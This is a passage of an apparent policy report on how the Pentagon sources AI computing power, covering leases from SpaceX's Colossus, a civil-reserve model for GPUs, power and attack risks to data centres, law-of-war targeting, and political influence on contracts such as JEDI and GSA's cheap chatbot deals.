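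In theory, the government could go further with the second power, which lets it allocate goods, for example by requiring every large data centre to reserve 5 per cent of its GPUs for defence. But Rozenshtein notes that the government has barely used this power since the Korean War. It can no longer seize a data centre under the act, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts.

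### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model

The Air Force has long had a similar problem with transport aircraft. If it bought enough for a major war, most would sit idle in peacetime. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines commit aircraft in advance in exchange for access to the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can call up the aircraft in three stages, depending on the size of the crisis. The airlines supply the crews and maintenance, and the government pays them for the flights. The Pentagon activated the fleet for the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, when it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines.

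A computing reserve could work in much the same way. If SpaceX pledged 5 per cent of the 770,000 GPUs at Colossus, the Pentagon could call on 38,500, nearly twice the extra 20,000 it needs in the example. In peacetime, commercial customers would rent the pledged chips at a discount and accept that they might lose them at a day's notice. If the discount was 20 per cent and the government covered it, keeping 20,000 GPUs on call would cost about $400 million a year.

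Some AI work would suit this arrangement better than air travel does because it is easier to interrupt. Developers save a model's progress at intervals during training, so they could stop for a month and resume from the last saved point.

An airliner can carry soldiers soon after it stops carrying tourists, but a commercial data centre can't take Secret data until the government has approved the building, the network and the staff. Chips pledged for Secret work would have to be in an approved hall from the start, where ordinary customers could not use them. A reserve would therefore work mainly for unclassified tasks such as logistics, translation of public material and training on public data.

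Another difficulty is that the need for airlift tends to peak when forces deploy and return, whereas a headquarters that comes to rely on AI agents may need them throughout a war. Commercial customers who would tolerate losing their chips for a few weeks might not agree to an interruption with no clear end.

### Interruption by the supplier or the site

SpaceX's right to take back its chips on 90 days' notice would leave a military customer little time to move, especially if the new site still needed approval. The customer should insist on longer notice, or on a right to keep using the chips until a replacement is running, even if it has to pay more.

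Electricity could fail without notice. During training, thousands of GPUs work at full power and then pause together to exchange results, so a large site's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds. These swings strain the engines and turbines that supply the site. Fortune interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), and several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centres.

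One of those people said that gas turbines at Colossus had cracked, and that the site had batteries to smooth out the swings and reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but a named executive described similar cracks at much smaller data centres in Britain, which makes the account more believable.

Batteries that smooth a few seconds of demand may be far too small to run the site after the turbines stop. A company training its own model can accept that risk because it loses only the work since the last save, but officers using AI agents during an attack can't wait for a restart. The Pentagon would need to know how long the site can run on backup power and whether that power also runs the cooling pumps, since a cabinet drawing 120 kilowatts overheats within minutes without cooling.

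A court could also order the turbines shut down. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines in Southaven without permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator later confirmed 46 turbines, and the energy-data firm Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

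In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that losing the power source would threaten national security, Scientific American reported. xAI's reply may be a good reason for a judge to leave the turbines on, but it also means the site had no adequate substitute for them, which is a warning to any military customer.

A second site greatly reduces downtime if it fails independently of the first. A site that works 99 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, while two independent sites like it would be down together for only about 53 minutes. Colossus and Colossus II would not be independent, because they are close together and have the same owner. Even distant sites can fail together if one company runs them, because a faulty software update can stop them all.

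### SpaceX's price rise during the Iran war

A supplier can also use its position to seek a higher price without cutting off service. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, a Reuters story (Jeans, May 2026), described a dispute over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. US forces were using it to guide LUCAS attack drones, which circle over a target area and then dive to explode on impact. Within weeks of the start of the Iran war, SpaceX executives told Pentagon officials that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000.

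The higher price was a monthly fee for aircraft. Pentagon officials objected that the drones used the connection for only minutes or hours before destroying themselves. But they agreed to pay, which almost doubled the cost of each drone from about $30,000. They tried to reopen the dispute over the price during a ceasefire in April.

The two sides also argued over a plan to give Iranians phone service directly from satellites. SpaceX proposed charging up to $500 million to start the service and $100 million a month to run it. Reuters could not determine whether they had reached an agreement.

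SpaceX did not respond to Reuters before publication. Musk later called the story "false" on X. He wrote that the civilian Starlink system had been improperly used for military purposes, and that "the company" was at fault, not the Pentagon. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called the reporting "wrong". Neither man identified an error, and Reuters cited Pentagon documents as well as people familiar with the talks, so its account of the price dispute is more convincing than the denials.

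Computing suppliers have less leverage than SpaceX has with Starlink, because several companies rent out GPUs while no other company has a comparable satellite network. SpaceX's leverage in computing would grow if the Pentagon adapted its software to Colossus and built a data hall there cleared for classified work, since moving to another supplier would then take months.

A rated order would give some protection, because it bars a supplier from charging more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The exclusion for communications services may put Starlink outside that rule. But the Starlink dispute was partly about which service was comparable, and a data-centre owner could likewise dispute what is comparable to an order for chips that the military wants immediately and won't give back. The Pentagon would do better to agree on the wartime price before it needs the capacity.

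Two other episodes involving Starlink show the risk of relying on one network. In 2022, Musk ordered the service turned off in parts of Ukraine as Ukrainian forces advanced, according to earlier Reuters reporting that Jeans cites. In summer 2025, an accidental global outage left the US Navy's unmanned boats drifting during tests. A second supplier would have helped in both cases.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

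On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that they "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. According to DefenseScoop, this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a US company's hyperscale data centre.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not stop every zone. Iranian drone strikes took two of the three zones in its UAE region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers who had spread their systems across two zones could lose both at once.

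The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 Amazon services were disrupted, including basic ones such as renting machines and storing files. The failures spread to banking, payments, food delivery and business software. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

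Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, but the effect on military work is unknown. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. He also writes that the Pentagon's cloud runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, but this claim is too broad because work classified Secret requires separate machines.

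DISA's rules also normally require military data to stay in the United States or on Pentagon premises. The strikes therefore probably didn't stop any classified American system, although the damaged buildings could have held data allowed there by an exception to the rules, or handled work for an allied force or a contractor.

Data centres are easy to disable from the air because their cooling units, generators and turbines stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that disabling some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Fences and guards do not protect against drones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that companies building them in the Middle East may need missile defences.

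Colossus is much farther from Iran, but a stronger enemy could reach it with long-range missiles, and saboteurs could launch small drones from nearby.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an "effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must bring a "definite military advantage" at the time. A data centre that runs targeting software meets the first condition through its use, even if most of its customers are banks. Whether it meets the second depends on what the attack would achieve. If the software would switch to another site within seconds, the attacker might gain very little.

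Even then, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In a data centre with four halls, for example, one might run targeting software while the others run a city's payments and hospital records. An attacker would have to weigh the likely deaths among the night staff and the damage to the three civilian halls against the military advantage.

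Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must also count patients who die because a hospital has lost its records. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that foreseeable indirect harm counts, while the Pentagon's Law of War Manual excludes harm that is too remote. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as hitting only the military hall. Destroying the chillers that the halls share might kill fewer people than bombing the halls, but it would also shut down the hospital's computers.

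The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and neither did Iran. But both are bound by customary law, which includes proportionality and much the same definition of a lawful target. The United States reads that definition more broadly than most governments do and includes some objects that sustain a war effort economically, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds the fighting. An enemy could use the same reading to argue that American data centres are lawful targets because AI companies' revenue or products sustain the US war effort.

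Iran's justification for the Bahrain strike is weak on the public evidence. Its Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means Iran attacked the building to find out what it was used for. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that a target is military. The wording may be a poor translation, and Iran may have had intelligence it didn't publish. But the US military's use of Amazon elsewhere does not make every Amazon building a lawful target.

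The defending side also has a duty to keep military targets away from civilians as far as feasible. If the Pentagon rented part of a commercial site for combat work, it would expose the other tenants and the staff to attack, so a separate building some distance away would be safer for them. The Army's plan to put commercial data centres on its bases would instead bring civilian sites close to military targets. A purely civilian data centre at Fort Bliss would not become a target just because the Army owned the land, but an attack on the base could damage it.

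### What protection would cost

The table estimates the cost of adding protection to the original lease for 20,000 GPUs. It uses Google's rate and the ownership costs assumed earlier, and leaves out the cost of secure construction.

| Protection | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second lease for 20,000 GPUs, reserved but idle | $2 billion a year | The supplier may still end the lease |
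| 20,000 commercial GPUs on call | $400 million a year, if the discount is 20 per cent | Unsuitable for secret work without an approved hall |
| The same work spread over four sites, any three of which can carry it | $670 million a year | No spare capacity if demand doubles |
| 20,000 government-owned GPUs | $2 billion to buy, then $120 million a year to run | Fixed capacity that ages, in a building an enemy can attack |

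The four-site option is cheaper than a full duplicate because it needs only about 26,670 GPUs in all, or 6,670 per site. If an attack or power failure stops one site, the other three still have 20,000. This works well for inference, where each site can handle different users' requests, but is much less suitable for training, which needs fast links between all the chips.

Using different companies for those sites would also protect against contract termination and sudden price rises. Smaller leases might cost more per chip, and engineers would have to keep the software working on each company's system. For classified work, each site and service would need its own approval. The Pentagon would also have to keep up-to-date spare copies of the models and data at every site, because the surviving machines would be of little use without them.

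If the government owns its chips, no provider can raise the rent or take them back, but the government still has to maintain its equipment and buy more. For example, DISA recently awarded Hewlett Packard Enterprise a $931 million agreement to modernise its data centres. That figure is the size of the deal, not the amount DISA has spent. A government data centre with no civilian tenants would be a clearer military target than a commercial one, though an attack on it would endanger fewer civilians.

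Owning chips at two or more distant sites is probably worth the money for work that can't stop, such as missile warning or intelligence for forces in combat. Travel forms and routine reports can wait. If half the wartime work in the example could wait, the Pentagon would need no extra GPUs, but commanders would have to decide in advance whose AI agents to switch off.

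## How size shapes the competition for contracts

Spreading work over several suppliers protects the Pentagon only if several can do it. The largest companies have a large advantage because much of what a military customer needs must be in place before it signs a contract. Smaller firms win contracts too, but they usually rely on a bigger company's computers or approvals.

### What size buys

Amazon can plan government data centres costing up to $50 billion before agencies have ordered the capacity. A small company would probably need a signed order to borrow the money for even one building, but an agency that needs capacity soon won't order it in a building that hasn't been built. Large companies also have an advantage in getting chips and electricity. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of GPUs is a more important customer to Nvidia than one that buys a few hundred, and it can afford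 its own power plant while others wait for a grid connection.

Classified work adds costs that hardly depend on the size of the site. Suppose that accreditation, cleared staff and separate management systems cost a supplier $30 million a year at one Secret site. If the site has 20,000 GPUs, that is $1,500 per GPU, or about 1.5 per cent of what Google pays SpaceX to rent one for a year. If it has 1,000 GPUs, it is $30,000 per GPU, or about 30 per cent. The smaller site would have to charge much more for the same computing. Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud since 2014 and can use many of the same people and procedures for its next customer.

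### SpaceX and its rivals

SpaceX already launches national security satellites, sells Starlink communications to the military and supports its missile tracking, as eWeek notes. Income from launches and Starlink can help pay for data centres before they have customers, although owning rockets doesn't make the GPUs in them faster. SpaceX could also cut the price of one product to win an order for another.

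| | Computing power | Foothold in government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, partly rented to other AI companies | Launches, Starlink and Grok | No data centre publicly known to have approval for secret work |
| Hyperscalers | Large commercial clouds and separate government ones | The JWCC cloud programme; Amazon and Microsoft also run classified clouds | The classified clouds lacked the newest chips in May 2026 |
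| CoreWeave | More than 1 gigawatt in early 2026 | A planned venture with Leidos | Needs Leidos for accreditation, and depends on a few big customers |
| Developers that rent, such as Anthropic and Reflection | Whatever they can lease | Their models | Can lose their machines, sometimes to a competitor |

CoreWeave is the company most exposed to price competition from SpaceX. Rooprai, summarising the Wall Street Journal, writes that SpaceX employees discussed competing more directly with neoclouds by charging AI customers less. SpaceX could afford to charge less for chips that would otherwise sit idle. On the earlier assumption that a GPU costs $500 a month to run, any rent above about 70 cents an hour is better than leaving it switched off. CoreWeave buys chips mainly to rent them out, so its rents must also cover the purchase. If a GPU cost $100,000, including its share of the building,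 and lasted five years, CoreWeave would need about $3 an hour before interest or profit.

That advantage lasts only as long as the chips would otherwise be idle. SpaceX has little reason to offer a new GPU at $2 an hour when Google pays more than $11. A deep discount makes more sense for older chips, or for a customer it particularly wants, and the Pentagon may well be one. Still, employees have only discussed the plan, and SpaceX has not published a price. The Pentagon would also need to know how long SpaceX intends to stay in the business. Fortune (2026) quotes one sceptic who asked whether renting out computing power is "a one-off thing" for the company.

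Developers that rent their machines are in a weaker position, even when they are worth many billions of dollars. Anthropic's models compete with Grok for government work, yet Anthropic pays Grok's owner, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month for computing power that SpaceX can take back on 90 days' notice. According to Fortune, Anthropic was also discussing a lease from Meta worth up to $10 billion over two years. That would be up to about $417 million a month, a third of what Anthropic pays SpaceX, so the lease would make up for only part of the computing power lost if SpaceX ended its deal.

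Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, which now rents Nvidia chips that SpaceX bought, Axios reported. The full rent is $150 million a month, so Nvidia's investment would cover little more than five months. Outside investors can get a small developer started, but it then needs revenue or more investors to keep renting chips.

### Grok for 42 cents

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies. Through its OneGov programme, it seeks one price for the whole government instead of letting each agency bargain alone. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have Grok for $0.42. That price covers a whole agency, whatever its size, until March 2027. GSA's online price list, *Buy SI*, still showed the offer on 25 November 2026. SpaceX inherited the deal when it acquired Grok's developer, xAI.

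If all 441 federal agencies signed up, they would pay $185 in total. Before the deal, an agency ordering 501 to 750 licences paid $25.67 per person, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk’s xAI for heavily discounted access*. At that price, an office of 600 people would have paid about $15,400. OpenAI had made a similar offer in August 2025, cutting ChatGPT Enterprise from $191 per user a year to $1 per agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

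Such an offer costs a company with idle GPUs much less than one that has to rent them. By the earlier estimate for chatbots, 100,000 regular users would need about 200 GPUs. A developer renting those at Google's rate would spend $20 million a year and receive a few dollars in revenue. A company with 200 idle GPUs of its own would spend about $1.2 million, mostly on electricity, staff and repairs.

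GSA's announcement suggests how xAI hoped to earn the money back. It describes an "upgrade path" for agencies to subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and security suited to FedRAMP or the Pentagon's impact levels. An agency whose staff keep reaching the cheap version's limits may pay for a better one. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies fit Grok into their work. Those engineers would learn what each agency needs, and the agency would come to rely on procedures built around Grok.

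OpenAI's $1 offer ended on 30 September 2026, by which time more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Agencies now pay by the token, at half the usual price. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an agency of 10,000 people who each make 20 ordinary chatbot requests a day would pay about $450,000 a year. If they gave the same number of tasks to AI agents, which might use 100 times as many tokens, the agency would pay about $45 million a year.

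Anthropic moved to a 40 per cent discount in October. Its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) put the government's savings at $1 billion. Saving that much would mean governments paying $1.5 billion for usage worth $2.5 billion at full price. No agency has promised to buy that much, and the discount also covers state and local governments. But Anthropic evidently expects its government business to be worth several times the $200 million ceiling of its lost Pentagon contract. It says weekly use of Claude for Government has grown about eightfold since February, when the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

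GSA defends the cheap offers as trials. Laura Stanton, who runs its procurement service, said agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", according to GSA. GSA also said it had kept the deals short to stop one model from dominating, as Fortune (2025) reported, although the Grok deal, at 18 months, was the longest. The new agreements have no minimum purchase, so an agency can leave at any time without penalty.

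Leaving may be expensive for an agency, though. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes agencies as already struggling with dependence on promotional prices. Paying by use is also hard to budget for. The analyst firm Gartner finds the bills hard to predict, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency that budgeted one dollar for its chatbot could have trouble finding several hundred thousand dollars the next year.

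Smaller companies can also offer nominal prices. Perplexity, an AI search company much smaller than Google or SpaceX, charges 25 cents per agency, the lowest price on GSA's list. A start-up can charge so little as long as its investors are willing to cover the cost. A small firm without such investors can't match the price and has to sell something that the large developers don't offer.

### Where size does not decide

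Anthropic was the first frontier developer to get a model approved for classified work, in late 2024, according to Scientific American. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI was second. Both were young companies that had a capable model and pursued approval early. They got it before Google, which was vastly larger and had its own models and cloud.

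Anthropic then lost its place because it would not accept the Pentagon's terms. Reflection accepted them and joined Google and Amazon on the list of companies approved in May to supply the classified networks. In June, Axios reported that Reflection was still training its models. The Pentagon had approved a small company without a finished frontier model, presumably because it wanted open models that it could run and change itself.

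Quality also counts, although it is hard to separate from size. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, told Vincent that Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. Grok may be faster because its model needs less computation. It may also have had more GPUs for each user, in which case the speed users noticed came partly from spare capacity.

Small companies often get in through partners. A developer can put its model on Amazon's accredited cloud without building a secure data centre, and CoreWeave hopes to use Leidos's experience in the same way. Selling directly is rarer. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, more than a year after its first AI deals. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, identifies the company as a Maryland firm that is offering discounts on software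 and pilot projects until September 2028. (It has no connection with USAi, GSA's own platform, beyond the confusing name.)

### How hard it was to replace Claude

People usually worry that a cheap or early product will lock the customer in. If 20,000 military staff each needed 20 hours to learn a new model, at $70 an hour, their time alone would cost $28 million. The existing supplier could then charge almost $28 million more than a rival over the first year before switching would save the customer money in that year. This is one reason for a supplier to give its product away at the start.

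The replacement of Claude is the best available test of how hard it is for the military to switch AI suppliers. Until early 2026, Claude was the only model approved for classified use. Michael described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they might depend on one software provider "without another alternative", according to Fortune (2026). President Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon up to six months to remove Claude.

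Scientific American described why replacing Claude would be slow. Staff had to detach it from each connected system separately, and any replacement needed security reviews. One specialist called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office could take months. Users also had to unlearn habits, because each model makes different kinds of mistakes. An analyst who knows which details Claude tends to miss will check for them, but won't yet know what to check for in ChatGPT.

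McNamee, citing The Washington Post, wrote that in March US forces were still using Claude in Maven for the war in Iran and would continue until a replacement was ready. Private companies moved faster, and ten defence start-ups were already dropping Claude. In June, the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

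On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had changed over "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. The remaining 10 per cent could also have been the hardest to move, since people tend to leave the most awkward systems until last.

The Pentagon has apparently stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report of 5 October carried in BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Korean journalist 정 (2026) writes in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude was in so many systems. The delay was probably shorter than two months, since the BBC's story appeared only five weeks after that deadline.

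It remains somewhat uncertain how fully the military has replaced Claude and how well the replacements work. The BBC's report may not apply to the NSA, which was negotiating its own contract with Anthropic in May. In late October, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice and Margaret Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. However, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites two news reports from March as its only evidence that the military was "struggling" to remove Claude, and those reports can't show what happened in the autumn. Michael's praise for the replacements doesn't settle the question either, because the Pentagon hasn't published a test comparing the old and new models on the same work.

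Replacing Claude took a little over seven months, during a war and under a presidential order. That is slow by commercial standards but much faster than building a data centre, which takes two or three years. The Pentagon was also lucky that Maven could accept other companies' models, so officers kept the same maps, data and controls. Replacing Palantir, which built Maven, or Amazon, which runs much of the classified cloud, would be considerably harder.

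### What the contract data can show

Brookings, a Washington research organisation, has counted federal AI contracts several times, most recently with the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found rapid growth, most of it at the Defense Department.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money obligated | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value of contracts | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
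| Agencies with AI contracts | 23 | 28 |

A follow-up article by Brookings puts the 2024 obligations at $355 million, which doesn't match the 966 per cent increase it also reports. The table instead uses the $675 million given in *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, the software company BP3's summary of the research, because that figure produces the stated increase.

The gap between the first two rows matters more than the error. Agencies had committed only about 8 per cent of the potential value in 2026, down from about 15 per cent in 2024. Potential value includes every option and ceiling, but the Pentagon may commit only a small part of a ceiling, as with the frontier AI agreements of 2025. A few contracts with very high ceilings could account for much of the $91.8 billion.

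Defense held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 per cent of their potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The average Defense contract could grow to about $69 million, compared with $2.6 million for other agencies. BP3 mistakenly applies the 98.9 per cent to the $7.2 billion actually obligated, but Defense's share of that money could be quite different. The research firm Deltek had earlier put Defense's share of AI obligations at 72 per cent for fiscal 2022 to 2024, according to the contractor-services company USFCR.

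These figures show that one buyer dominates, but not whether a few sellers do. IBM calls the market concentrated because two industry codes, professional, scientific and technical services and information, account for 98 per cent of spending. But thousands of companies share those codes, including consultancies with two employees. Executive Gov reported that the professional services code alone had more than 95 per cent in the first round, so by this measure spending has, if anything, become slightly less concentrated.

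Brookings found in an earlier round that new contracts under the information code had a potential value of $2.2 billion, compared with $5 million for existing ones, and had overtaken professional services. The information code includes software publishers and companies that host data, so agencies may have begun to buy more finished products and fewer research projects. That would favour companies with large clouds and popular models. The evidence is weak, however, because a single large contract could produce the same jump.

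The method has other limits. The researchers count only contracts labelled as AI, so they may miss GPUs that an agency rents under a general cloud contract. Classified contracts don't appear in public data. Subcontracting also hides sellers, because a payment for a language model inside Maven could appear under Palantir's name. Deltek found that small businesses held 35 per cent of federal AI contracts, but those contracts could easily account for a much smaller share of the money.

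The Brookings data don't establish that spending is concentrating among the largest suppliers. Showing this would require annual totals of the money agencies obligate to the top five or ten, including subcontracts, and the published figures don't provide them. The claim may well be true, especially for classified computing, where very few companies have approved data centres.

### Several suppliers, or less dependence on all of them

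Toh and Mullins place the problem in a history going back to the Second World War, when government planners set the terms on which companies made weapons. From the 1970s the government handed more of the development to private firms and lost much of its own ability to build, maintain and buy complex systems. Officials expected competition to lower costs, but defence companies merged after the Cold War until a handful dominated, and the savings mostly did not appear.

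They see AI as repeating that history. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The military mostly rents its other AI too. They think this leaves it little power to inspect or change the tools it uses to help decide whom to attack. They also point to systems so dependent on one vendor that the military can barely switch to a better or safer alternative.

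They propose that the government rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee the most important parts of its AI, starting with the data that models learn from and analyse. They would still let it buy commercial technology. They accept that the change would be inefficient at first and cost money up front, which makes their case more credible than a promise of instant savings would.

The Pentagon responds by buying from several companies. Michael argues that the lead among models can change every month, perhaps every week, and that if the department had relied on one that fell behind, its forces would have been stuck with it. Having several suppliers also gives the department an alternative when one raises its price or refuses the department's terms. GenAI.mil follows this policy by offering models from three companies. Each extra model needs its own approval and testing, but the scramble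 to replace Claude suggests that the extra work is worthwhile.

Buying from several companies works only while several can still compete. SpaceX entered the military launch market as a challenger to the established rocket companies, and by 2025 it dominated that market. In computing, by contrast, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others can all afford to stay in the market. The Pentagon could help keep the computing market open by requiring that its data and applications can move between clouds, and by paying for new entrants' accreditation before it needs their services.

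The two sides are partly arguing about different dependencies. The Pentagon has three good models to choose from, so it need not fear losing any one of them, and the experience with Claude supports Michael on that point. Toh and Mullins are more persuasive about the software and data around the models, where the department has fewer alternatives. The $29.5 billion AI Arsenal would not remove that dependence by itself, because even if the government owned all its GPUs, it would still need a licence from Palantir to run Maven on them.

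## How political backing shapes the competition for contracts

A company's size and its political backing both affect whether it sells AI to the military. Politicians set the budgets, and they can help a data centre get built or block it. They can also press officials to pick a supplier, ban one, or restrict what a supplier releases.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a favoured company could gain |
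|---|---|---|
| Budget | The president and Congress | Money for the kind of product it sells |
| Permits and lawsuits over data centres | Regulators, the Justice Department and judges | Computing power before its rivals have it |
| Choice of supplier | Pentagon officials | The contract |
| Exclusion of a supplier | The president or the defence secretary | One rival fewer |
| Regulation of products | The White House and the Commerce Department | Freedom to release a model while a rival waits |

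A company with political backing may still have the best product. Proving that politics changed the outcome of a competition requires knowing who would have won on technical merit alone, and the public record often isn't enough to determine that.

### JEDI, the $10 billion cloud contract

In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. One company would get the whole contract, so the losers had a strong reason to challenge it. Oracle protested to the GAO, Congress's auditor, within two weeks and later sued, but it lost both times.

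At first, critics accused the Pentagon of favouring Amazon. Two Republican congressmen complained in October 2018 that some requirements seemed to suit one company, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). Bloomberg obtained a 33-page dossier alleging multiple conflicts of interest involving Pentagon officials and Amazon.

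On 18 July 2019, when only Amazon and Microsoft were left in the competition, President Trump said publicly that he was getting "tremendous complaints" about the contract and that his administration would take a long look at it. *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019) noted that Trump was a critic of Amazon, whose founder, Jeff Bezos, also owns The Washington Post. A former aide to Jim Mattis, the defence secretary until the end of 2018, wrote in a book that Trump had told Mattis in the summer of 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid.

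The Pentagon chose Microsoft for the contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging pressure from the White House, and in February 2020 a judge ordered the Pentagon to stop work on it. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that the Pentagon had made a mistake in evaluating one part of Microsoft's proposal, a reason unrelated to Trump.

The inspector general's office interviewed more than 80 people and concluded that the Pentagon had run the competition lawfully. The officials who scored the bids said nobody had pressed them to favour either company, and White House staff did not know who most of these officials were. But Pentagon lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about contacts with the White House, citing a "presidential communications privilege". The White House would allow only written answers, which its lawyers would review first, and the investigators rejected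 those terms. They therefore could not determine what the White House had said to senior officials. They also did not assess whether Microsoft's proposal was better than Amazon's.

The Department of Defense's *Statement on the DOD IG Report on JEDI Cloud Procurement* said that neither the White House nor the department's leaders had influenced the career officials who chose the contractor. An Amazon spokesperson said the inspector general's report "couldn't assess political interference", according to The Washington Times (2020). The Project On Government Oversight's *IG report shows just how problematic the JEDI contract process has been* objected to the use of the presidential communications privilege, which protects a president's candid talks with close advisers, because this contract did not call for a presidential decision. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, later criticized the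 report in a letter to the inspector general's office.

The critics have the better argument because evaluators can report only the pressure that reaches them. A political leader can help a bidder earlier, without speaking to the evaluators, by delaying a competition or changing its requirements.

The investigators confirmed ethical lapses involving both bidders. Deap Ubhi, a Pentagon product manager, worked on JEDI while arranging a job at Amazon, and Stacy Cummings, a senior acquisition official, took part while owning Microsoft shares. The investigators also found that the Pentagon wrongly sent Microsoft's confidential information to Amazon after the award. They did not substantiate the complaints against Mattis and four other former officials.

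The Pentagon re-examined the two bids in 2020 and chose Microsoft again. In April 2021 a judge refused to throw out Amazon's claim of political bias. The Pentagon cancelled the contract that July, saying the contract no longer met its needs, and no court ruled on whether the claim was true.

Either company could have won on merit alone. Amazon had the longer record in classified cloud work, but the Pentagon's evaluators preferred Microsoft twice. The replacement contract, JWCC, went to both companies, along with Google and Oracle, in December 2022, almost four and a half years after the first invitation to bid. Trump's remarks probably added to that delay, even if they didn't change the winner, because Amazon could cite them in a claim that the Pentagon seems not to have wanted to fight in court.

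### The Mississippi pollution lawsuit

The administration has openly taken xAI's side in the NAACP's lawsuit over the gas turbines in Southaven that power Colossus II. The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint described at least 27 turbines without permits. Together they could generate 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

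The plant has since grown. Katherine Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) put the number of turbines at 69 in October. The NAACP's lawyers now estimate that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Stopping the turbines would hurt xAI far more than the penalties. If each of the first 27 turbines counted as a separate violation, a year of penalties would come to about $1.2 billion. At the ratio of power to chips in Google's lease, 495 megawatts can run about 270,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would earn about $2.3 billion a month at the rate Google pays.

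xAI notes in its defence that Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that it needed no permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The regulator has since allowed some of the turbines to run for another five months because the permanent turbines, which have permits, are late.

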